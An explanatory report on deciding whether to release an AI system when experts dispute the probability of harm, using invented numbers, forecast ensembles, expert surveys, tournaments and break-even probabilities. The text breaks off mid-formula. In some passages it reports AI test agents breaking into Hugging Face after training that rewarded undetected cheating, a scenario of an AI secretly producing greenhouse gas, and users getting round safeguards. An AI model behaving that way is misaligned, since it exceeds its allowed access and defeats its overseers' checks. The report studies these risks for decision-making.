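# Deciding whether to deploy an AI system when the probabilities behind the risk forecast are disputed judgements

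## The decision and the numbers it rests on

A company that has built an AI system must decide whether to release it to everyone, release it in part (to fewer users, or without some of its abilities), or hold it back. A regulator with the power to approve releases faces the same three options. Either one must weigh the good the system would do against its drawbacks, mainly the chance of serious harm, such as the system helping someone make a biological weapon. This requires a probability of the harm, and competent people give very different ones for advanced AI systems. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when the results of a choice are uncertain, has several rules for acting on a disputed probability, but they sometimes recommend different things.

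Governments have begun to ask for risk estimates anyway. The Code of Practice under the EU AI Act asks its signatories, who develop the most advanced AI models, to estimate and model systemic risk using "state of the art" methods. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that the Code does not define the phrase and that specialists do not agree on what it should mean.

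### Expected value

The standard way to compare options with uncertain results is by expected value. Multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the products, and choose the option with the highest total. In the notation of Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, u(s, a) is the value of taking action a when the world is in state s, and p(s|o) is the probability of that state given what the decision-maker has observed. The expected value of the action is then

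U(a|o) = Σ p(s|o) × u(s, a), summed over all the states s.

This example uses invented numbers for a hypothetical AI system. Full release is worth 100 units, limited release 40, and holding the system back 0. A severe accident subtracts 10,000 units from the value of either release. An accident is one-tenth as likely under limited release as under full release.

Suppose everyone accepts an accident probability of 0.002 under full release. Full release has a benefit of 100, and an accident would cause a loss of 10,000, so the expected value is 100 − 0.002 × 10,000 = 80. Limited release has a benefit of 40 and an accident probability of 0.0002, so its expected value is 40 − 0.0002 × 10,000 = 38. Full release therefore has the higher expected value.

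A single release produces either 100 units or −9,900, never 80. The figure of 80 is easiest to interpret as an average for someone who makes the same decision many times. A thousand such releases would gain 100,000 units and lose about 20,000 to two accidents, which leaves 80 units per release. A developer deciding about one system has no other releases to average over.

### Ensembles and likelihood weights

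The calculation above used a single forecast, meaning one account of how an AI system could cause harm, which gives a probability of a severe accident. Usually there are several rival forecasts of the same outcome, together called an ensemble. Weather and climate scientists have worked with ensembles for much longer than AI researchers have, and have documented the practice better.

*Making confident decisions with model ensembles* describes how insurers price hurricane cover on the Atlantic coast of the United States. Risk Management Solutions, a firm that sells hurricane predictions to insurers, uses 13 rival forecasts. One of its two basic methods extrapolates from past landfalls, and the other estimates how many storms will form in the Atlantic basin and what share will reach the coast. Running each method with and without sea temperatures from the Indian and Pacific oceans gives four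 forecasts. Each of the four has two further variants. One assumes that a quiet spell in the 1970s and 1980s was part of a natural cycle and will return, while the other assumes that particles in the atmosphere, mostly volcanic, cooled the sea and that the quiet spell is not due to return. This gives 12 forecasts, and a long-run average of past storms is the thirteenth. The two explanations of the quiet spell cannot both be right, so the forecasts reflect scientific disagreement as well as differences of method. An assessment by a Florida state commission used 972 forecasts.

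The ensemble for the invented AI system has three forecasts. In forecast A, the safeguards hold and an accident needs several unlikely failures at once. In forecast B, determined users sometimes get round the safeguards. In forecast C, the system's behaviour in tests is a poor guide to its behaviour in use. Each forecast has its own accident probability, and therefore its own expected values, calculated as already shown.

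| | Forecast A | Forecast B | Forecast C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident probability, full release | 0.0001 | 0.002 | 0.03 |
| Accident probability, limited release | 0.00001 | 0.0002 | 0.003 |
| Expected value of full release | 99 | 80 | −200 |
| Expected value of limited release | 39.9 | 38 | 10 |
| Expected value of holding | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Full release is the best option if A or B is right and by far the worst if C is right. Limited release beats holding in every column, though by only 10 units under C. The case is hard because the columns differ so much. *Making confident decisions with model ensembles* uses a simplified hurricane example in which the probabilities from ten forecasts range from 0.0061 to 0.0092, a factor of about 1.5. Here the probability under C is 300 times the probability under A.

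To get from three columns to one, a decision-maker can give each forecast a likelihood weight: the probability that this forecast is the right one. *Combining Experts' Causal Judgments* (2020) sets the idea out as a list of pairs, each made up of one expert's picture of the causes at work and the policymaker's prior confidence that the expert is correct. Two experts in one of its examples receive 0.6 and 0.7, which add up to more than 1 because both of them may be right. Forecasts A, B and C exclude one another, so their weights must sum to exactly 1. The overall accident probability is then the weighted average

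p = (weight of A × 0.0001) + (weight of B × 0.002) + (weight of C × 0.03).

Making the weights sum to 1 assumes that the right forecast is on the list. For an analyst who doubts this, *Modelplasticity and Abductive Decision Making* (2022) proposes treating the weighted mixture as a first draft and correcting it as data come in. This is sensible when there is plenty of data, but someone deciding whether to release a new AI system has to choose before there is any record of accidents to correct the draft with.

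### Known, disputed and unlisted

The weights in a hurricane ensemble, the odds in a dice game and the weight on forecast C are all probabilities and go into the same formula, but the grounds for them differ greatly. The economist Frank Knight made the classic distinction between risk and uncertainty in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). He used "risk" when people know how outcomes are distributed over a group of instances, either by calculation, as with dice, or from statistics, as with house fires. He used "uncertainty" when nobody can form such a group because the case is nearly unique.

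Knight's example was a manufacturer who calculates whether to expand his factory and ends up with an estimate. Knight argued that it makes no sense to ask for the true probability that the estimate is wrong, because there are too few similar decisions to tabulate. The manufacturer still judges how likely he is to be right, and acts on that judgement. Knight described a person acting on "an estimate of the chance that his estimate of the chance of an event" is correct, which is very close to a likelihood weight. He treated the distinction between the cases as a matter of degree, since nothing is wholly unlike everything else. He also thought it made no practical difference to a person facing one isolated choice, who would treat the estimate like any other probability.

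The more common term today for unknown or disputed probabilities is "ambiguity", from the decision theorist Daniel Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). His simplest case has two urns, one with 50 red balls and 50 black, and the other with red and black balls in an undisclosed proportion. A person may think red and black equally likely in both urns and still feel that the two judgements differ in quality. Ellsberg thought ambiguity depended on the amount, type and reliability of the information, and on how far it agreed. He wrote that ambiguity can be high even where information is plentiful, if opinions conflict.

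Advanced AI fits that description fairly well. Engineers can estimate the chance of a reactor accident by breaking it down into failures of pumps, valves and operators, putting a probability on each, and using a diagram of how the failures combine to calculate the overall probability. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 did this for nuclear power in the United States. The method requires someone to specify the ways of failing in advance, and Jackson and colleagues argue that nobody can do this for general-purpose AI systems working in open-ended settings. AI specialists dispute the structure of the scenarios as well as the numbers in them. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that human experts do not converge on a figure for the largest of these risks, that AI threatens human existence.

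Under both risk and ambiguity, the decision-maker at least knows what could happen. Sometimes, though, nobody has listed the outcome. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with medicine. A regulator worried that a new drug will damage the liver knows what liver damage looks like and how much harm it does, but not how often the drug will cause it. With advanced AI, the list of possible harms is incomplete. The paper sorts catastrophes into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined, and those that nobody has imagined yet, and it proposes organised scenario-writing to move events from the third group into the second. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. A federal programme has asked them to estimate their losses from a car bomb at a named street corner in Atlanta, with 100 pounds of explosive, a stated quantity of radioactive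 caesium and a given wind. No such bomb has gone off, but once the scenario is written down, an underwriter can attach a loss and a probability to it.

The word "uncertainty" has more than one meaning in this literature. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Benk and Sokol, 2026) follows a usage in which it means a situation with unlisted outcomes, whereas Knight's uncertainty covers what Ellsberg called ambiguity. The paper also notes that Leonard Savage, who gave expected-value reasoning with personal probabilities its modern foundation, thought it "ridiculous" to apply the theory where the possible states of the world are unknown. The invented example is within Savage's limit, because everyone in it agrees on what a severe accident is and what it would cost, and they disagree only about how probable it is. A decision-maker could reserve, say, 2% of the weight for "none of the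 above", but would then need an accident probability for that case and would have no account of events from which to derive it.

### Calibration

The obvious way to settle a dispute over probabilities is to check whose past forecasts have been accurate. The usual test is calibration. *Learning from Experts* (2008) gives the standard definition: an expert is calibrated if, among all the occasions on which they gave an event a certain probability, the event happened on that share. For example, when a calibrated weather forecaster announces a 30% chance of rain, it rains on about 30% of those days.

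A forecast can be calibrated without being useful. Simeone points out that a predictor that ignores all the evidence and always gives the overall average is perfectly calibrated. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella that day. Calibration is still a real test, because we can check whether a forecaster with a long record meets it.

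Two kinds of number in the example would need checking. One is the accident probability inside a forecast, such as the 0.03 in C. In principle, a thousand releases of similar systems would test it, since C implies about 30 accidents. The other is the 40% weight on C itself, which couldn't be tested this way even in principle. C is either the right account of this system or it is not, so there is no series of occasions over which to count how often it was true.

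We also learn very little from a single outcome. Suppose someone gives A, B and C the weights 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, releases the system in full, and no accident happens. That result was 97% likely under C and 99.99% likely under A, so it only slightly favours A over C. By Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities given new evidence, the weight on C falls from 0.400 to 0.393.

Hurricane forecasters have better evidence for their weights, because they can test each forecasting model on past seasons that were not used to build it and weight it by its score. But the main database of hurricanes hitting the American coast has only about 300 storms, a third of them major. Usable records cover at most 120 years, while the British regulator wants insurers to fail no more than once in 200 years. *Making confident decisions with model ensembles* concludes that this is too little data for weighted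 averages to be a reliable guide. If so, weights on AI forecasts have even less support, because there is no comparable record of severe accidents to score the forecasts against.

A weight without a frequency behind it can still have a definite meaning. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) explains that risk scientists often interpret such personal probabilities by comparing them with coins and dice. Someone who gives C a weight of 0.4 thinks it is as likely to be right as they are to draw a marked ball from an urn in which four of the ten balls are marked. Other people can then understand what that person believes, but not whether they should believe it too. To decide that, they can look at the person's track record. Knight noted that people judge one another's judgement all the time by lumping together decisions on all sorts of subjects, and he thought such ratings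 were mostly intuitive. A team that has forecast other things well deserves a hearing, but how far its skill carries over to accidents with a new AI system is another judgement that can't be checked.

### Two teams, one table

Two teams advise the developer in the invented example. They have the same test results and accept every number in the table, but disagree about the likelihood weights. The optimistic team gives A, B and C weights of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, while the cautious team gives them 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40. Each team calculates the overall probability of an accident under full release by multiplying each weight by the matching accident probability and adding the results.

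| | From A | From B | From C | Accident probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic team | 0.70 × 0.0001 = 0.00007 | 0.25 × 0.002 = 0.0005 | 0.05 × 0.03 = 0.0015 | 0.00207 |
| Cautious team | 0.3 × 0.0001 = 0.00003 | 0.3 × 0.002 = 0.0006 | 0.4 × 0.03 = 0.012 | 0.01263 |

On the optimistic team's estimates, full release has an expected value of 100 − 0.00207 × 10,000 = 79.3, and limited release has an expected value of 40 − 0.000207 × 10,000 = 37.9, so the team recommends full release. On the cautious team's estimates, the values are 100 − 0.01263 × 10,000 = −26.3 for full release and 40 − 0.001263 × 10,000 = 27.4 for limited release. That team recommends limited release, and would rather withhold the system than release it in full.

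Forecast C accounts for 95% of the cautious team's accident probability and nearly three quarters of the optimistic team's, although the optimists think it only 5% likely to be right. The two recommendations therefore depend largely on the probability each team gives Forecast C, which is the number with the least evidence behind it.

The developer could average the two sets of weights, which statisticians call pooling, but would first have to decide how much each team's opinion should count. That would be easier if one team had made a mistake, ignored a test result, or had a bad record on similar questions. Suppose none of that is true and both teams are competent. The developer must still decide whether to release the system, release it in part, or hold it back.

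## What the weights rest on

The developer cannot yet tell which team is right about forecast C, but it can ask each team where its numbers came from. Estimates of AI risk mostly come from questioning experts, forecasting tournaments, calculations that break a path to harm into steps, and tests of AI models. All of these mix measurement with judgement. This matters because anyone who doubts a measurement can repeat it, while the quality of a judgement depends on who made it and what evidence they had.

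None of these methods produces likelihood weights directly. Survey respondents give one overall probability without reporting the weights behind it. A calculation or a test gives the probability of harm under one account of the danger, but not the probability that the account is right.

### Asking experts

The simplest method is a survey. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* reports how 1,321 AI researchers answered when asked the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI. Their median answer was 5%, their mean was 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. The mean is about three times the median because some researchers gave very high answers, so anyone who quotes a single "experts' figure" has to choose between the two. The survey measured the researchers' opinions, and the probabilities they gave are judgements.

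AI models' estimates vary much less. Their mean answer to the same question was 10.2%, and the middle 90% of models gave answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. Estimates from newer models vary less than those from older ones. This agreement is weak evidence that 10% is right, because the models learned from much the same human writing and may be repeating the same passages.

Structured elicitation is more careful than a survey. In a Delphi study, experts give estimates, discuss their reasons, and then estimate again. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes one on how AI would change ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a firm's files and demand payment. Nine of the 43 security experts approached agreed to take part. For each quantity, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence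 that the truth lay between the two. They all estimated again after an online workshop. One attack scenario required 50 such estimates from each person, which took weeks or months. Jackson and colleagues report doubts that the method suits AI risk, partly because it takes so much time and partly because few people know both AI development and the field where the harm would happen.

Experts may misjudge how uncertain they are even after discussion. An expert who disagrees with most of the group has some reason to give a wide range, so Murray and colleagues checked whether the outliers did so. The correlation between distance from the group's average and width of range averaged 0.38 across experts, with individual values from 0.08 to 0.8. One expert apparently overlooked the starting figure for a world without AI and gave a value three times lower.

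Experts have less to judge when the question is narrower. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* asked experts to estimate the probability that at least one attack in 2026 by a worm (a program that copies itself from computer to computer) would cost $10 billion or more. Their median estimate roughly tripled when they assumed that a particular AI capability was widely available. Tests can measure whether an AI model has that capability, so the experts only have to judge what would follow. But GovAI warns that the sample was small and the evidence fragmentary.

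### Tournaments

A forecasting tournament asks many people the same questions and scores their answers as events unfold. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage process lasting four months. The tournament rewarded accurate predictions and written reasons that made other people's predictions more accurate.

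The participants had good reason to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor cite that finding in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, along with the spread of answers about human extinction from AI by 2100. The institute later compared a group sceptical of the risk with a group concerned about it. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, gives a probability of 0.001 for the sceptical group and 0.25 for the concerned group.

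| Who answered | Median or group figure | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, survey | 5% | Middle 90%: 0% to 70% |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | 3% | Middle half: 0.25% to 12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | 0.38% | Top quarter: 1% or more |
| Sceptical group, later study | 0.1% | |
| Concerned group, later study | 25% | |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the survey asked about existential catastrophe and the tournament about extinction by a given date. The groups in the later study also differed in opinion from the start, so the 250-fold gap between them shows how far apart the two camps are, not how much a typical sample of experts would vary. Still, Narayanan and Kapoor report that many of the disagreements in that study came from differences in worldview that go beyond AI. If so, another round of tests might not get the developer's two teams to agree either.

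The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers 38 of the 172 questions, now that some of the short-term ones have answers. Participants underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a probability of 2.3% and experts 8.6%. Across that question and three standard tests of AI ability, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, against 24.6% from the experts. These results on AI progress don't support Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier view that, if anyone uses these estimates at all, the superforecasters' deserve more trust than the AI experts'.

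The resolved questions don't show that the experts were right about extinction either. Across the 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were too optimistic about green technology. Individual participants did no better than a simple rule that nothing would change. The institute also found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on these questions and their views about long-term risk. A developer therefore can't use this track record to choose between 3% and 0.38%. The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030.

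### Calculating the risk in steps

Engineers usually prefer to break a risk into parts, and Murray and colleagues, several of them from the research organisation SaferAI, did this for nine kinds of cyberattack. The scenarios run from phishing emails sent by amateurs to espionage by states. In each, the expected yearly loss is

number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × damage per success.

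The probability of success is itself a product of probabilities, one for each step an attacker must get through, such as entering the network, gaining higher privileges and moving between machines. Each expert estimated the chance of passing each step, given that the attacker had passed the one before. Small changes in these probabilities compound. A four-step attack succeeds about 6% of the time if the attacker passes each step with probability 0.5, and about 13% of the time if AI raises each probability to 0.6.

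Some of the inputs are measurements, including the starting figures for a world without AI and AI models' scores on two collections of hacking tasks. The starting figures come largely from incident reports, police data and security firms. Criminals seldom publish their failures and victims often hide attacks, so an expert reviewed each set of figures. To link the two kinds of measurement, people have to judge how many more criminals will attack, and how much more often they will succeed, if an AI model can solve a certain hacking task.

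Nine human experts judged that link for one scenario, ransomware against small firms. For the other eight, Murray and colleagues had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as five invented specialists, and one human expert checked for implausible values. On the ransomware scenario, which both groups judged, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Because the factors are multiplied together, the two groups' figures for the increase in total risk could differ more than tenfold. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) also compares panels of simulated experts with these human panels. It notes that suitable human studies are scarce, which makes it hard to know when simulated experts can stand in for people.

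The way an estimator expresses uncertainty can also change the risk estimate. In two of the nine scenarios, present-day AI seemed to reduce the risk, partly because the simulated experts thought current tools would hinder a skilled attacker, and partly because they gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the starting figures had. Where the starting range had a long upper tail, trimming it lowered the average, although nobody had found evidence that very costly attacks had become rarer.

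Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at present. They think publishing the numbers is useful because experts can then find the exact step on which they disagree. In *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a critic objected that attacks might multiply if they became very profitable, and that defenders would respond. A SaferAI author accepted both points but doubted that asking experts for the total directly would be better, since this puts even more pressure on them. The same author said SaferAI is taking a more qualitative approach to loss of control over AI, where the steps are harder to list.

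In the invented example, a calculation like this could produce forecast B, because people get round safeguards in a series of steps. Forecast C is much harder to calculate this way. Even a perfect calculation for B would supply only the 0.002 in B's column, not the weight on B.

### Extrapolating from tests

A developer might test an AI model on a thousand requests and then release it to users who send billions. If each request has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing dangerous instructions, the test has about a 1% chance of revealing the problem, but a million real requests would almost certainly produce dangerous instructions at least once.

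Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to estimate the risk of such rare failures before release. They measure the probability that each test request will lead to a bad answer, rather than only recording whether it did. For example, they sample many answers to the same request or read off the probabilities that the AI model assigns to particular words. Most requests are nearly harmless, and a few account for most of the risk. The researchers therefore look at how the probability of a bad answer to the worst requests rises as the number of requests grows.

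If p is the probability that a request produces the bad behaviour, Jones and colleagues convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p. They assume that, among the most dangerous requests, the score that only one request in n exceeds follows a straight line:

log(1/n) = aψ + b.

They estimate a and b from the ten highest scores in the test, then extend the line to much larger n. In one set of trials, they used 900 requests to predict the worst case among 90,000, and 86% of the predictions were within a factor of ten of the true value. Underestimates matter most here because they make a system look safer than it is. Over a wider range of trials on the worst request, the method's predictions were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

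The probabilities for the tested requests are measured, but the straight line is an assumption, as is the condition that real users send the same kinds of request as the testers did. Many of the experiments also used a stand-in for harm, such as the chance that an answer about making chlorine gas contains the word "bleach". The result is the probability of a bad answer, so someone still has to judge how often a bad answer leads to a severe accident. The method also assumes that behaviour in tests is a good guide to behaviour in use, and forecast C rests on the opposite assumption. Better extrapolation can improve the numbers in forecasts A and B, but it can't determine how much weight the two teams should give C.

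### The case against using the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that probabilities of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide public policy. Their concern is with governments, which owe people a justification for restricting them. They don't object to forecasting as research, or to companies using it in their own decisions. A forecaster could justify a probability by pointing to past cases, a theory, or a record of being right, but they argue that none of these is available.

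Estimating a probability from past cases requires a reference class, a set of earlier events similar enough to learn from. A car insurer uses accidents among similar drivers. For extinction from AI, people have suggested the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution, and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build AI far more capable than people, or lose control of it. They accept that uniqueness is a matter of degree, as Knight did, but consider extinction from AI an extreme case.

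A good theory can make up for missing cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that caused a global catastrophe, but astronomers can estimate the odds because they have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls as size increases. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how much dust would darken the skies and ruin harvests. Narayanan and Kapoor find no comparable basis for estimating AI risk, which depends on technical progress and on what governments do. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, but Narayanan and Kapoor consider the assumptions far shakier than those about asteroids and add that such estimates don't address loss of control.

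The remaining basis for the weights is the forecaster's record. If someone who had predicted many elections correctly announced that aliens would land within a year, we wouldn't believe it, because skill at predicting elections is little evidence of skill at predicting alien landings. Even if skill did carry over, a statistical problem raised by Narayanan and Kapoor would remain: ordinary scoring barely penalizes forecasters for exaggerating very small probabilities.

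They show this with a thought experiment. Two forecasters, F and G, predict events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Both know every true probability. F always reports it. G does too, unless it is below 1%, in which case G reports 1%, even for an event with a one-in-a-million chance. F is plainly better. How many predictions would it take for F to have a 95% chance of the higher score?

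Under the log score, a forecaster receives the logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened. G's minimum, ε, is 0.01 here. F and G differ only on the fraction ε of events whose true probability is below ε. F's expected lead on those events is of order ε, so its lead averaged over all events is of order ε², or about one ten-thousandth of a point. Random variation in the scores is much larger. A single score has a variance of about 0.1, so the average of N scores has a random error of about √(0.1/N). For this error to be smaller than F's lead, N must be of order 1/ε⁴, which is a hundred million. With the Brier score, which squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, the lead shrinks to order ε³ and N rises to about a trillion.

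These figures assume that F and G predict different events, so luck affects each one's score separately. If they answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out, and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough under the log score, with the other assumptions unchanged. F and G would disagree on only about 1,000 of them. An insurer with thousands of comparable small risks could therefore detect G's error eventually, but a developer doesn't have a thousand comparable AI releases to score. Forecasts A and B put the accident probability at 0.0001 and 0.002, both well below G's minimum, so a forecaster could have an excellent record and still be unable to help decide between them.

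Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the errors are mostly overestimates. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to study it, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The log score also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero to something that happens, so forecasters have reason to avoid very low probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor set aside reasons why forecasters might guess too low, on the grounds that the burden of proof lies with those who want restrictions. This is reasonable when a government is considering a ban, but less convincing for a release that could injure people who never agreed to it, because the release also needs justifying.

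### Replies to the critics

The developer has to make a choice, even if it is to hold the system back. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes this reply by comparing AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart after launch in 1986. The engineers who had warned against the launch had no large statistical trials to cite either. The paper argues that rough, contested probabilities are normal in risk management, and that people have to work with them whenever doing nothing is itself a choice.

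A decision made without stated probabilities still implies something about them. In the example, if full release had a 5% chance of causing an accident, its expected value would be 100 − 0.05 × 10,000 = −400. A developer who accepts the example's values and releases the system in full is therefore acting as though the probability is well below 5%. Narayanan and Kapoor's own advice includes a judgement of this kind, since they say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. This argument is sound, but a choice implies only a range for the probability and doesn't show that a particular figure, such as the cautious team's 0.01263, deserves belief.

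People can also check a stated probability and break it into its components, which they can't do with a description of the risk as "serious" or "remote". Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, tested this on a problem where the outcomes can be observed. Training an AI model on data with a narrow flaw sometimes makes it misbehave much more widely. Forecasters estimated the probability that a given dataset would noticeably increase a given kind of misbehaviour, such as flattering the user. The benchmark contained more than 5,000 such questions, and the researchers compared the predictions with what happened after training.

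Leading AI models did badly when asked for the probability directly. On a test set balanced so that guessing would score 50%, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48.8% and Claude Fable 5 scored 51.0%. Chen and colleagues then split the problem up. An AI model read the data and rated how strongly and how broadly the data encouraged misbehaviour, and a simple formula combined those ratings with how often that failure had occurred before and how prone the AI model already was to it. This method scored 69.7%. Because they had outcomes to compare with, Chen and colleagues could show that splitting the problem up helped. But the misbehaviour appeared in about 22% of the original test cases, and they measured it with multiple-choice questions. Success at that frequency is very weak evidence that the method would work for accidents with a probability of 0.0001.

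A November 2026 essay in the Breakthrough Journal, which covers technology and the environment, takes a position between the two sides. Its writers are sceptical of claims that AI will cause extinction but accept that it brings real risks. Drawing on earlier disputes over climate change and nuclear power, they recommend examining the actual paths to catastrophe, and the assumptions and mathematics behind any precise-looking figure. They criticise a 2025 RAND Corporation study of how AI might cause extinction. The study ruled out nuclear war as a cause because there are too few warheads, but found it plausible that AI could secretly make enough greenhouse gas to cause extinction. The writers ask why an AI able to take over that much industry in secret could not also build more warheads.

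The essay also argues that commentators read too much into alarming tests. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The essay attributes this to the test conditions, which included impossible tasks, a poorly secured environment, safeguards that OpenAI had switched off, and training that had rewarded undetected cheating. It finds no clear evidence of this kind of dangerous behaviour in commercial products with reasonable safeguards. This is a fair reason not to treat the incident as a sample of ordinary use. But if behaviour differs that much between tests and use, a good test result is also less reassuring, which is the claim in forecast C. The same incident could therefore make both the optimistic and the cautious teams more confident in their own weights.

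### Allowing for a flawed argument

A developer's safety argument may end with a very small number, and then the main danger may be that the argument is wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is really the probability of disaster given that the calculation is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then

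P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a safety argument for the invented system puts the accident probability at 0.0001. The developer thinks there is a 1% chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and that if it does, the accident probability is 3%. The total is

0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.03 = 0.000099 + 0.0003 = 0.000399,

or about 0.0004. That is four times the stated figure, and about three quarters of it comes from the chance of a flaw. Checking the arithmetic inside the argument more closely would barely change the result unless it also reduced the chance that the whole argument is wrong.

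The chance that the reasoning behind a risk estimate is flawed can raise the probability far above the estimate. Some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist speaking at a conference put the probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. Nobody's reasoning is reliable enough to justify a probability that low. Ord and colleagues give a less extreme example, in which a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the report is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if the report is flawed, the total probability is just over one in a million.

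A 1% chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract 0.1% to 1% of biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. About 1% to 2% of medication doses in hospitals are wrong, even though mistakes there can kill. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results had errors, though most were small.

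To estimate the chance that an argument is flawed, Ord and colleagues suggest looking separately at its background theory, its application of that theory to the case, and its calculations. For the AI system, the theory might be that testing reveals how a system will behave, and the application would be a description of this system's safeguards and users. If the developer gives the three parts probabilities of 0.995, 0.996 and 0.999 of being good enough, each assuming the earlier parts are, the whole argument is sound with probability 0.995 × 0.996 × 0.999, or about 0.99. These probabilities are still judgements, and Narayanan and Kapoor make the same point about forecasting in general when they argue that no calculation can give the probability that it is itself wrong.

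The allowance for a flaw matters mainly when the estimated risk is very low, because the true risk then has far more room to be above the estimate than below it. A flaw in a middling estimate could just as easily mean that the risk is lower than claimed. For forecast B, the same 1% and 3% would raise the accident probability only from 0.002 to about 0.0023.

A second, independent argument can reduce the problem. If two arguments both support a probability of 0.0001 and each has a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is only 1 in 10,000, and the total falls back to about 0.000103. This works only if the arguments are independent, since two that rely on the same test results could fail together.

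The developer should also avoid counting the same doubt twice. The 3% in this calculation is forecast C's accident probability. A team that gives C some weight because the safety argument might fail has already allowed for that possibility, and shouldn't also adjust forecast A for it. The three columns of the example therefore keep their original numbers.

### Questions to ask about a weight

Risk scientists have a way of recording how much lies behind a number. As *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* explains, they can give a range instead of a single value and grade the knowledge behind it as strong, moderate or weak. Careful work with little data still gets the grade "weak", because the grade describes the evidence and not the skill of the people who used it. Both teams' weights on forecast C would probably get that grade. The developer can still find out which parts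 of each weight have some support by asking the team that produced it:

- Which inputs did someone measure, and which did someone judge?
- Did the measurements involve this AI system, with the users and safeguards it will have after release?
- Has anyone scored the people behind the weight on events about as rare as this one?
- Did they reach their figures separately, or had they already seen a published median?
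- Which single judgement changes the result most, and how widely do competent people differ on it?
- How strong is the evidence that the forecast is right and, as a separate question that Lohn recommends asking, how strong is the evidence that it is wrong?
- How likely is it that the whole argument is flawed, and does the weight already allow for that?

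## Finding out whether the disagreement changes the choice

The answers to those questions may not bring the two teams any closer on forecast C. Before spending more time on the weights, the developer should check whether the disagreement affects which option it should choose. Two people can disagree about a probability by a factor of ten and still prefer the same option, in which case nobody has to settle which of them is right.

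### Break-even probabilities

To check whether the disagreement changes the choice, the developer works out how likely an accident would have to be for a different option to become the best one. The accident probability at which two options have equal expected value is their break-even probability.

Let p be the overall probability of a severe accident under full release. Limited release has a tenth of that probability, so the expected values are

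- full release: 100 − 10,000p
- limited release: 40 − 1,000p
- holding: 0.

Setting each pair equal gives three break-even probabilities:

- full and limited release: 100 − 10,000p = 40 − 1,000p, so p = 60/9,000, or about 0.0067
- full release and holding: 100 − 10,000p = 0, so p = 0.01
- limited release and holding: 40 − 1,000p = 0, so p = 0.04.

Full release is best when p is below 0.0067, limited release is best between 0.0067 and 0.04, and holding is best above 0.04. At 0.01, full release and holding are both worth nothing. That threshold matters only if limited release is unavailable, because limited release is worth 30 units at that probability.

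The optimistic team's accident probability (0.00207) and the cautious team's (0.01263) fall on either side of 0.0067, so their disagreement changes the choice. But both are well below 0.04, so neither team favours holding. Even if C is certainly right, the accident probability is only 0.03, so no set of weights on A, B and C would justify holding, and anyone who wants to hold the system back has to dispute something other than the weights.

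### The weight at which the choice flips

The teams disagree about weights, so it helps to turn the break-even probability into a weight. Let w be the weight on forecast C. The optimistic team gives A 0.70 and B 0.25, which means that if C is wrong, it expects an accident probability of (0.70 × 0.0001 + 0.25 × 0.002)/0.95 = 0.0006. If the team keeps the same ratio of A to B and changes only its view of C, then

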